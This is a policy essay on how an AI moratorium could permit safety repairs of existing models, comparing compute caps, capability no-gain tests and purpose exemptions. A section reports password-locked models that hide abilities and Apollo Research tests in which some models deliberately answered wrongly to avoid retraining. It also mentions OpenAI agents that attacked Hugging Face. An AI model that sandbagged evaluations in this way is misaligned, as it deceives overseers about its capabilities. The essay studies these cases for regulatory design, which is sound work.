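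Miotti has no separate rule for post-training. His cap applies to the compute "required to develop" a system, which leaves open whether later retraining counts toward it. If it does, a model that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train could only ever have 10^23 FLOP of retraining. If it doesn't, the only limit on retraining would be the treaty's ban on human-level AI. MIRI's draft is clearer on this point, and it leaves existing models in service.

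### What a repair costs in FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act applies to them, approximate the compute in a training run for some large language models as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, another word for weights, and D the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. About two of the six operations go into running the model forwards over a token, and about four into working backwards to find out how each weight should change. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. For these, P is the number in use, known as the active parameters.

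Fine-tuning a model with 10^11 active parameters on 6 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^9 = 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. This is well below 10^22, even though 6 billion tokens is a very large fine-tuning set, equal to three million conversations of 2,000 tokens each.

In RL, the model also has to generate the attempts it trains on, which takes another forward pass and raises the total to about eight operations per parameter per token. For a model with 10^11 parameters, a run over 10^11 generated tokens, or ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, would take 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would supervise this run, which would be 20% below the threshold for the post-training ban. Thirteen such runs would total 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the general limit.

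| Work on a model with 10^11 active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 2,400 safety examples of 2,000 tokens, read three times | 1.4 × 10^7 | 9 × 10^18 | No report needed |
| Fine-tuning on a very large set | 6 × 10^9 | 3.6 × 10^21 | No report needed |
| One RL run | 10^11 | 8 × 10^22 | Legal, with supervision |
| Two RL runs, if inspectors add them together | 2 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Above the post-training limit |
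| Thirteen RL runs, if inspectors add them together | 1.3 × 10^12 | 1.04 × 10^24 | Above the general limit too |

The training set in the first row is about the size of the best one that Chen and colleagues found for Claude. A thousand such patches to a model of this size would use less than 10^22 FLOP. A compute limit therefore works well for small fixes, because developers could make them at once and inspectors could ignore them.

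The formula does not depend on what the tokens contain. Ten million attempts at refusing to help with a cyberattack use as much compute as ten million attempts of the same length at a programming problem. Above 10^22, the inspectors in MIRI's scheme would see the code and data and could tell the two apart, but the same limits would apply to both.

Whether the example run is legal can depend on small decisions about counting. If the model that grades the attempts is as large as the one in training and reads each attempt once, it adds about two more operations per parameter per token and brings the total to 10^23, exactly the limit. MIRI's draft doesn't mention graders. The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train them. It also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10^22 FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10^23. An error of that size does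 little harm when a law only requires paperwork, but under a ban developers would have a reason to exploit it. A treaty would need its own counting rules and some way to check the developer's figure against the hardware.

### When a retrained model counts as a new one

A ban on new models needs a rule for when a modified model counts as new. The European Union and California already have such rules, though they use them to decide who must document and report on a model.

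The European Commission treats a developer's own model as the same model from the start of the large pretraining run, whatever the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. It chose this broad definition because developers distil, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under a moratorium, this definition would let developers retrain their models without limit.

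Other companies that modify the model face a stricter rule. A company becomes the legal provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final text clarifies that this rule applies only to such downstream companies. The Commission calls the threshold an "indicative criterion", so it suggests but doesn't settle whether the modification significantly changes what the model can do or the risk it poses. If a company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, its threshold for the most advanced class of models is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

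The Commission chose a fraction because retraining a model with ten times as many parameters on the same data takes ten times the FLOP. A fixed limit would therefore allow much more retraining on small models than on large ones. MIRI's limits have this flaw. For a model with 10^10 active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough for RL on more than a trillion tokens, but for one with 10^12 it is enough for only about 12 billion.

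But a third is far too much for a moratorium. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what outside researchers have estimated for GPT-4, a third is 6.7 × 10^24. That is almost seven times MIRI's general limit, 67 times its limit on post-training, and enough for 83 of the example RL runs. The Commission did not intend the fraction to cover ordinary updates. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may have met the criterion in 2025.

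California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the law's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, that total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as cumulative compute. A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train would exceed the threshold on the 63rd example RL run, even though each run adds less than a thousandth of the total.

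An earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill also defined "post-training modification" broadly enough to include giving a model tools or data and removing its safeguards. Neither requires training, so a FLOP count can miss both.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, had the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also covered models that a company had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Cumulative counting can miss these models because a distilled model has new weights and a small compute total of its own. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely.

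A moratorium couldn't just use California's method with a lower threshold. Most frontier models passed 10^24 FLOP during pretraining, so even the smallest safety patch to them would break a cumulative cap at that level. The count has to restart when the moratorium begins. MIRI's draft restarts it by classifying all later training of pre-moratorium models as post-training, but it limits the compute of each run without limiting the total.

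### Large gains from small runs

Any compute limit relies on small runs producing small changes in ability. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt this. It examines ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it produce several answers and pick one, and expresses each gain as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by as much. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. The gains were estimated from published benchmark scores, and a method that greatly improved one kind of task often did little for others.

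For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, MIRI's post-training limit is 0.5% of the training compute. That would rule out some fine-tuning and permit the rest. Several other methods of improving a model leave its weights unchanged, so no limit on training compute would affect them. Miotti anticipated this, and cites new prompting techniques as one reason his cap would have to come down over time.

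Later evidence is more direct. The reasoning model s1.1-32B gained 22.6 points on maths and science tests after training on a thousand worked solutions. If each solution was 20,000 tokens long and training went through the set five times, which is probably an overestimate, the formula gives about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report.

In September 2025, DeepSeek described in *Nature* how it had trained R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model R1, by applying RL to one of its existing general models. The score on the AIME, a hard school maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, less than 4% of the chip time that DeepSeek had reported for training the general model. At full speed, those chips would have performed 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, but no real run reaches full speed. If they averaged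 a quarter of it, the run took 9 × 10^22 FLOP and would have been legal under MIRI's draft, with inspectors watching. At a third, it would have exceeded the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP and been illegal. The limit is therefore very close to the compute used for one of the best-known jumps in ability that a developer has achieved by post-training alone.

Weibo spent less that November on post-training VibeThinker-1.5B, the predecessor of VibeThinker-3B, the small maths model that Latif and colleagues later repaired. The company put the cost at $7,800, or about 3,900 chip-hours. The total was below 10^22 FLOP, and so exempt from reporting, unless the chips ran at more than 70% of full speed, which is unlikely. The model scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, against 70.0% for the full R1, but was far behind R1 on graduate-level science questions. Latif and colleagues' tests of the larger model suggest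 that the maths ability is real.

All three results come from models that were behind the frontier or had never had reasoning training, so a known method could still produce a large gain. Today's leading models have already had much of this training, and another 10^22 FLOP would probably add less. Companies that advanced the frontier used far more compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A run of that size would exceed a limit of 10^23 FLOP many times over.

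Supporters of a compute limit can fairly conclude that it would hold back the strongest models while letting weaker ones catch up. But if the moratorium requires each developer to stay at its current capability level, the limit is a weak safeguard, because the gains that take the least compute are those that bring a weaker model closer to the leading ones.

Scher and colleagues have a partial answer for the supervised band. Inspectors could test the models it produces, and if the tests showed that small runs had started to produce unexpectedly large gains, the agency could lower the limits. The agency would get no reports on runs below 10^22. Lowering the reporting threshold for work on existing frontier models, while keeping it at 10^22 for new ones, would fix part of this, but ordinary safety patches would then need paperwork too unless the threshold stayed above about 10^20.

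### Splitting runs

MIRI's limits apply to each run, but the definition doesn't say when one run ends and the next begins. A developer could legally do the example RL run thirteen times, starting each time from the weights the last run produced. Inspectors would see a report on each run and could refuse the later ones, but runs below 10^22 FLOP don't have to be reported. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, by Scher and colleagues' figures, and the draft lets anyone keep that many chips outside the monitored data centres. In a year, their owner could do about fifty runs just below the reporting threshold and use 5 × 10^23 FLOP on one model, five times the post-training limit.

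The draft's restrictions on research would forbid "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That might catch a new way to spread one run over many small sites, but a developer who saves the model and resumes training the next week is using an ordinary method. Scher and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, who are more useful against a company with hundreds of staff than against one person with a rack of chips. That person would need an open model to work on, though, since the leading American companies keep their weights secret.

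Drafters could close most of the gap by combining MIRI's low limit with California's way of counting. Each reference model would have one compute budget, shared by all later runs on it and its descendants. With a budget of 10^23 FLOP, the second RL run would be illegal. Inspectors would need a record of which weights came from which, because a developer could train twelve versions in parallel and average their weights, or use the best one to generate training data for the others.

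The European Commission's guidelines count the training compute behind the weights a developer merges. They also count the compute for generating private training data, including data the developer discards. If a model writes a hundred answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all hundred counts. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the model that wrote the answers. Under a moratorium, that omission would let a developer use one model's compute budget to train new skills, then pass them to a second model for only the compute needed to generate the training data. The developer could also use far more compute on the second model by training it from scratch, because MIRI's draft allows up to 10^24 FLOP for pretraining a new model, ten times what it allows for repairs to an old one.

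A fixed budget carries its own safety risk. A developer that used it all on routine updates in the first year would have nothing left if a serious fault appeared in the third year. An annual allowance would avoid that but would let total retraining compute grow.

### Better methods and longer tasks

Training methods improve, so the same number of FLOP can produce a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, in under three years a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. A single invention can reduce the compute needed by more than a year of ordinary progress does. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues worry in particular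 about an invention that makes much better use of fine-tuning, because it might come with little warning.

Their main reply is the separate restriction on research into better training methods. They also made the limits adjustable. The head of the agency could lower a threshold at once when delay would be dangerous, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Miotti would have governments meet at least once a year to review the cap. Both also left a margin in their initial limits. MIRI's general limit is below the compute used to train several strong open models of 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose it partly as a buffer against progress.

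If the agency cut the post-training limit by a factor of three each year to match the estimated rate of progress, the limit would fall from 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^22 after one year and 1.1 × 10^22 after two. The example RL run would be illegal from the first cut. Better methods might also let the same repair use fewer tokens, but the model being repaired would stay the same size and need the same compute per token. Research restrictions and a list of approved techniques would also slow the spread of better methods, including those for safety work.

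The compute limit would matter most for faults that appear only in long tasks. A developer can correct a bad answer to a single question with a few thousand short examples. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face developed their behaviour over long stretches of unsupervised work, and training it out might require the model to attempt many such tasks and have each attempt scored. If one attempt takes a million tokens, the 10^11 tokens in the example run would cover 100,000 attempts. That may be enough for one fault, but there is little published work on how many attempts such a repair would take. A developer that needed twice as many would have to split the run or ask for an exemption.

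## Limits on measured capability

Under a capability limit, a developer could use as many FLOP as a repair needed, provided that the finished model was no more capable than its stored reference model. The developer could also restore abilities lost in a safety patch, up to the reference score. It would be hard to tell when the model had reached that level, because every score is an estimate and depends on how the evaluators ran the test.

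### Running the comparison

Evaluators would choose the tests before any developer submitted a patch. They would need separate scores for hacking, biology, programming, long unsupervised tasks and any other capability the moratorium covers, because a model that gains 15 points in hacking and loses 15 in translation has the same average as before. They would also have to keep many of the tasks secret. Benchmark designers usually do this to stop developers from training on the answers and inflating their scores. Under a no-gain rule, a developer that knew the tasks could instead train the patched model to fail them and hide any gain.

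Next, the evaluators would fix the elicitation effort, meaning how long a model may reason, which tools it gets, how many attempts count, and how many days staff may spend improving the prompts. Both models must get the same effort, so evaluators can't reuse the reference model's old score. Evaluators in 2029 will know better ways to prompt a model than they did in 2026, and if they compared a new score with a three-year-old one, they would attribute gains from better prompting to the patch. They therefore need the reference model's weights, and working hardware to run them on, to retest it alongside each new version.

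Refusals also distort scores. A model that refuses half the questions on a biology test will score low even if it could answer them correctly, and a patch that makes it refuse fewer harmless questions will raise its score without teaching it any biology. Evaluators could test copies of the model from before and after the patch, with the filters off and the refusals trained out. Guo and colleagues' work with a hundred harmless examples suggests that removing refusals takes little training, but the same training lowered exam scores in their small models, which would distort the comparison.

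The evaluators then need a tolerance, the largest measured gain they will accept. It can't be zero, because an unchanged model would by chance score higher than its reference about half the time. If the gain is within the tolerance, the patched model goes into service. Otherwise the developer rolls back to the previous version and deletes the rejected weights, since keeping them would mean storing a stronger model. Rolling back also brings back the original fault, so a false alarm reduces safety.

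### What 500 tasks can show

Suppose the reference model solves 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%. With 500 other tasks of the same kind, it might have solved 290 or 312. The standard error, the usual measure of this kind of luck, for the difference between two versions' scores is

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks each version attempts. For p = 0.6 and n = 500, it is 3.1 points. By convention, statisticians treat a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 6 points, and smaller gains disappear in the noise. Even a true gain of 6 points would cross that line only half the time, because luck lowers the measured gain as often as it raises it.

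The chance of detecting a true gain of a given size is the test's power. To detect a gain of d with 80% power, evaluators need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

tasks per version, where 0.84 is the extra margin that 80% power requires. For a gain of 2 points, that is about 9,400 tasks.

| Tasks per version | Standard error of the difference | Gain that counts as real | True gain detected 80% of the time |
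|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.1 points | 6.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 9,400 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 37,600 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Halving the smallest detectable gain requires four times as many tasks. This is feasible for multiple-choice questions, since MMLU alone has about 14,000, but not for the long tasks that matter most. If 9,400 tasks each take a skilled person 16 hours, having one person do each task once, to show that it can be done and how long it takes, would require about 75 working years.

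Evaluators need far fewer tasks if they give both versions the same ones, because then only the tasks on which the versions' results differ add noise. If a narrow patch changes the result on one task in ten, the standard error with 500 tasks falls to about 1.4 points, and 2,000 tasks are enough to detect a 2-point gain. But the same model often solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next, so the two versions' results may differ on many more tasks than the patch affected. Running each task several times and averaging the results would reduce this problem but require more computation.

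So far, a patch passes unless the evaluators can show a gain. A treaty could instead require the developer to show that any gain is smaller than the tolerance. Makers of generic drugs must similarly show that the body absorbs their product to nearly the same extent as the original. With 500 separate tasks per version, a 2-point tolerance and 95% confidence, a patch that changed nothing would fail this stricter test about five times in six. With 7,400 tasks it would pass four times in five. When tasks are scarce, the strict rule therefore blocks harmless repairs, while the lenient rule lets real gains through. A drafter might reasonably use the strict rule for hacking and biology, where a missed gain could do the most damage, and the lenient one elsewhere.

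Repeated testing creates two further problems. If evaluators run twenty separate tests, each with a 2.5% chance of flagging an unchanged model, there is a 40% chance of at least one false flag. To bring that back to 2.5%, they would have to raise the 6-point line to more than 9 points on every test. Developers can also exploit repetition by submitting several versions of a patch. A patch with a true gain of 8 points has about a 27% chance of scoring below the 6-point line, so a developer that submitted three nearly identical versions would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one through. Pooling the results of all three submissions would mostly remove that advantage.

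### Ten patches of 1.5 points

The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of tasks. Suppose a developer releases ten patches that each add 1.5 points, taking the model from 60% to 75%, and evaluators compare each version with the previous one on 500 tasks. Each patch has about a 93% chance of passing. There is about an even chance that at least one of the ten fails, but the developer could then redo that patch and keep the other nine.

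A model's capability could rise over successive safety updates without anyone cheating. Sun and colleagues mixed coding and maths problems into their safety training to stop the model losing ability, and a developer that did so in every update might well make its model slightly more capable each time.

If the evaluators instead compare every version with the reference model, they measure the cumulative gain. After three patches, the true gain of 4.5 points is still below the threshold. After six it is 9 points, which the evaluators would detect about five times in six, and after ten they would almost certainly detect it. The developer can still gain a few points within the tolerance, but cannot repeat that gain with each patch.

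A developer has several models, however, and someone must decide which one is the reference. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures include an unreleased internal model a further step beyond GPT-6.2. If the reference were the strongest model a developer had in storage, the developer could improve every model it sells to that level and call the work maintenance. Giving each model its own reference would prevent this, but inspectors would have more models to store and retest.

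### The software around the model

On September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. A harness is the software that gives a model its task, carries out its moves and manages what it can remember. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got the lower score with its Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and the higher one with a harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize regards the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

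The 37-point gap arose with no change to the weights, and it is six times the smallest gain detectable with 500 tasks. Evaluators who switched harnesses between testing the reference model and the patched one could therefore find almost any result. They could avoid this by always using the same neutral harness, but then they would miss real increases in the capability customers get when the developer improves its own harness.

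Better weights and a better harness can also reinforce each other. Suppose a patched model scores 61% and its reference model 60% with an old harness, but 80% and 70% with a new one. The patch looks harmless with the old harness but adds 10 points with the new one, perhaps because the developer trained the model to use the new harness's memory features. Evaluators would find this only by testing both models with both harnesses, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever a better harness appeared. They would also have to decide whether the 10 points that the new harness adds to the reference model break the rule. On a strict reading of "more capable model" they don't, since the weights are the same. A moratorium meant to limit what AI systems can do would need to limit the harness as well.

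### Tests that have run out of room

In March 2026, the best score by any leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5%. Six months later, Astra reached 99.9% with the more favourable harness, a score so high that the test can't show even a large further improvement. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the same pattern over a longer period, with GPT-4 largely saturating the benchmarks that researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

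A halt should reduce this problem, since the models are supposed to stop improving. Evaluators could use one set of tests for years, provided the reference model fails enough of them to leave room for higher scores. But they would first have to build that set and find out whether it measures ability beyond the frontier, when no existing model can do well on it.

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, has reached the limit of what it can reliably measure with one of the most widely quoted measures of capability. The measure, a model's time horizon, is an estimate of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In its May 2026 update to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably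 measure longer horizons. In June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. If Mythos Preview were a reference model, METR might not be able to reliably detect a patch that doubled its horizon to 32 hours.

### Models that do badly on purpose

A low score may also mean that the model was capable of more than it showed, since developers can train a model to hide its abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would have recorded the weaker model's score. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability. Evaluators could therefore test for hidden abilities this way if they are allowed to fine-tune a copy of the patched model, but they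 could not rely on prompting alone.

A model may also underperform without anyone having trained it to. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test and documents indicating that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately gave wrong answers. The settings were artificial and the models much weaker than today's, but a no-gain rule creates almost the same situation, because a patched model that scores too high is retrained or deleted. Current models' training data probably includes descriptions of such rules. Evaluators would have to look for signs of deliberate underperformance, such as a patched model that fails easy questions and solves hard ones.

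### The gates proposed in November 2026

On November 30, the heads of the two companies with perhaps the most to lose from a capability limit each proposed one. Both proposals are gates rather than no-gain rules, because they would let a developer pass a given level of capability once it has adequate safeguards.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei described two ways to slow AI down. Governments could limit the computing power used for AI research and development, or they could block the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet, he would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, such as CAISSI, the federal Center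 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. He does not suggest any values for them.

Altman and Brockman's limit on AI's capability relative to people would apply even to a perfectly aligned system because, they argue, people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. They would relax the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants the safeguards required at the first of their capability thresholds to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, NDTV Profit reports. The proposal gives no numbers for the limit or the thresholds.

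Proposals also differ on who would apply such limits. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. Amodei, by contrast, wants legislation.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI does name a measure, though. Pachocki had proposed a week earlier that developers compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. For N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

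L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. A lower L means better prediction. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, its models began to solve open mathematics problems.

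Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross a shared limit until they have better ways to monitor what models do, such as a successor to reading their written reasoning. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects more transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. But Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a regulator that set a gate at 0.70 would be guessing which abilities lay beyond it.

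Perplexity is close to useless as the only test of maintenance because it measures the model as pretraining left it, before any retraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's own list of the metric's weaknesses, including that learning to reason step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. A moratorium that began with GPT-4 and tested only perplexity would have allowed almost all of that progress as maintenance.

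The measure could still help inspectors notice a developer that quietly resumed pretraining an old model, provided they measured the model before and after on the same data. Comparing different companies is harder because each uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief has said their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz thinks changes within one family of models matter most at first. A no-gain rule needs only that kind of comparison. Even there, he notes a worry that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

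Perplexity also has an unknown lower limit, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Pachocki expects that as models approach this limit, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If so, a fixed tolerance of 0.01, for example, would allow a bigger gain in ability each time developers used it.

### Capability gates against compute caps

Gates have a clear advantage over compute caps because they don't need to be lowered as training methods improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, favours perplexity over compute alone for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Gates also restrict repairs less. A developer could do the thirteen RL runs that would break MIRI's limits if inspectors added them together, and those runs would help its case at a gate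 by showing that the safeguards had improved.

Amodei's argument about incentives is stronger for pacing than for a moratorium. Under a compute cap, a company that doubles its safety spending is still not allowed to train a larger model. Under a safety gate, that spending could let it advance sooner than its rivals. Under a full halt, no company is allowed to advance, so safety work can't bring that reward, though it can still keep an existing model in service.

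The main argument for a compute cap is that a developer knows a run's FLOP beforehand but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. By then, the company may be using the model internally, and a thief could copy it. Capability limits are easier to apply to maintenance, because the developer starts from a model whose abilities evaluators have already measured. A small patch is unlikely to produce a wholly unfamiliar model, and if the result is too capable, the developer can delete it. Large RL runs on old models are more like new development, so evaluators would do better to test the model several times during the run than to wait for the end.

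Gates also give companies more room to argue than a FLOP count does, because "sufficient safeguards" could mean almost anything. In his commentary on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. He supports mandatory testing but points out that the big companies already have their models tested before release, and that a bad result would not necessarily stop the release.

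A no-gain rule for maintenance gives companies less room to argue than a gate does, because evaluators compare two models on the same tasks and don't have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. But a gate's threshold can be set far above the measurement noise, while a no-gain rule requires evaluators to detect small differences. With 500 tasks, they can't reliably enforce a limit much tighter than 6 points on any one ability, so they couldn't verify compliance with a treaty that required "no increase."

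## Exemptions based on purpose

Under a purpose test, inspectors would ask only what a piece of work is for, so evaluators would not have to detect a two-point gain. But much AI research aims at both safety and capability, and the people who want permission know its purpose best.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who signed it. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts. They wanted research to continue, and asked developers to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable,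 transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".

A model that gives more correct answers about medicine or tax law is more capable, so improving GPT-4's accuracy enough would have produced a more powerful model, which the signatories wanted to forbid. The letter has no rule for deciding when a permitted improvement in accuracy becomes a prohibited increase in power, and nobody had to settle the question because no major lab paused. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came almost entirely after pretraining, the company could have described most of it as making an existing system more accurate.

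### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic adopted a narrower rule on November 30, 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (Amodei's essay, quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety work is exempt, so alignment and security staff can start using the model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

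He wants Congress to go further. Diario TI describes his proposal as an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for any much more capable model, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety work would again be exempt. He would still let companies use AI to assist development, and aims only to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Both versions restrict what a company does with a finished model but do not restrict training. During the 14 days, Anthropic may run RL on older models and pretrain another model, though it separately postponed its next pretraining run. It may also use the previous model for the capability research that it may not do with the new one.

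That last freedom greatly weakens the rule. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the wait with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which estimates how much AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are so short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but a much simpler calculation also gives a short delay. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from its dangerous end. Even if each wait stopped all research, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. These delays are all far shorter than the extra year or two that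 Amodei hopes to gain.

A complete ban on using AI for capability research would slow progress more. According to Tech Trenches, a software developer's newsletter, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. On the central estimates, Anthropic's models would be improving at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI help.

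When the wait is short, it doesn't matter very much where Anthropic draws the line between safety and capability research. If it wrongly counts a project as safety work, the project gets the new model two weeks early, but in a moratorium of several years the same mistake would let the project run for years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, even allowing for companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. If governments followed his advice, any exemption for that research would have to withstand years of pressure.

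Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Amodei's essay, as Tech Trenches reads it, mentions that an evaluator could make that judgment, but does not commit anyone to check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record. Amodei writes that nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, which Tech Trenches calls a fair criticism of his own experiment. He uses the point to argue for legislation, but his essay names no bill for the speed limit, so there is no statutory definition of safety work either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight whatever its essays propose, Diario TI reports.

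The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports a waiting period but would begin it only when the company releases the model to the public. He argues that customers may trick a released model into doing harm, but that this is a smaller risk than having the model build its successor, so a company unwilling to take the smaller risk shouldn't take the larger one (summarised in AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Starting at release would also let outsiders see when the waiting period began, though not what the company did with the model in the meantime.

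### MIRI's restricted research

MIRI's draft treaty would regulate research by its likely effect on capability, whatever the researcher intends. Article VIII lists five categories of restricted research and contains no exemption for safety. The right-hand column below is an illustration, not treaty text.

| Restricted research | Safety work that could fall under it |
|---|---|
| Better methods for creating frontier models, if they would raise capability or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI | A form of RL that corrects a fault in fewer attempts |
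| Training spread over many sites, or suited to ordinary consumer hardware | Methods that let university groups test safety retraining without a data centre |
| AI based on something other than machine learning | Systems built from explicit rules, so that people can check each step |
| Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their parts | Chips with a built-in component that reports what they compute |
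| Faster or more efficient AI chips | The inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday suggest, if they run models more efficiently than today's |

A Research Controls division of the new international agency would classify all restricted research as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring by their government and review by the division. Governments would have to stop banned work and could not support it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

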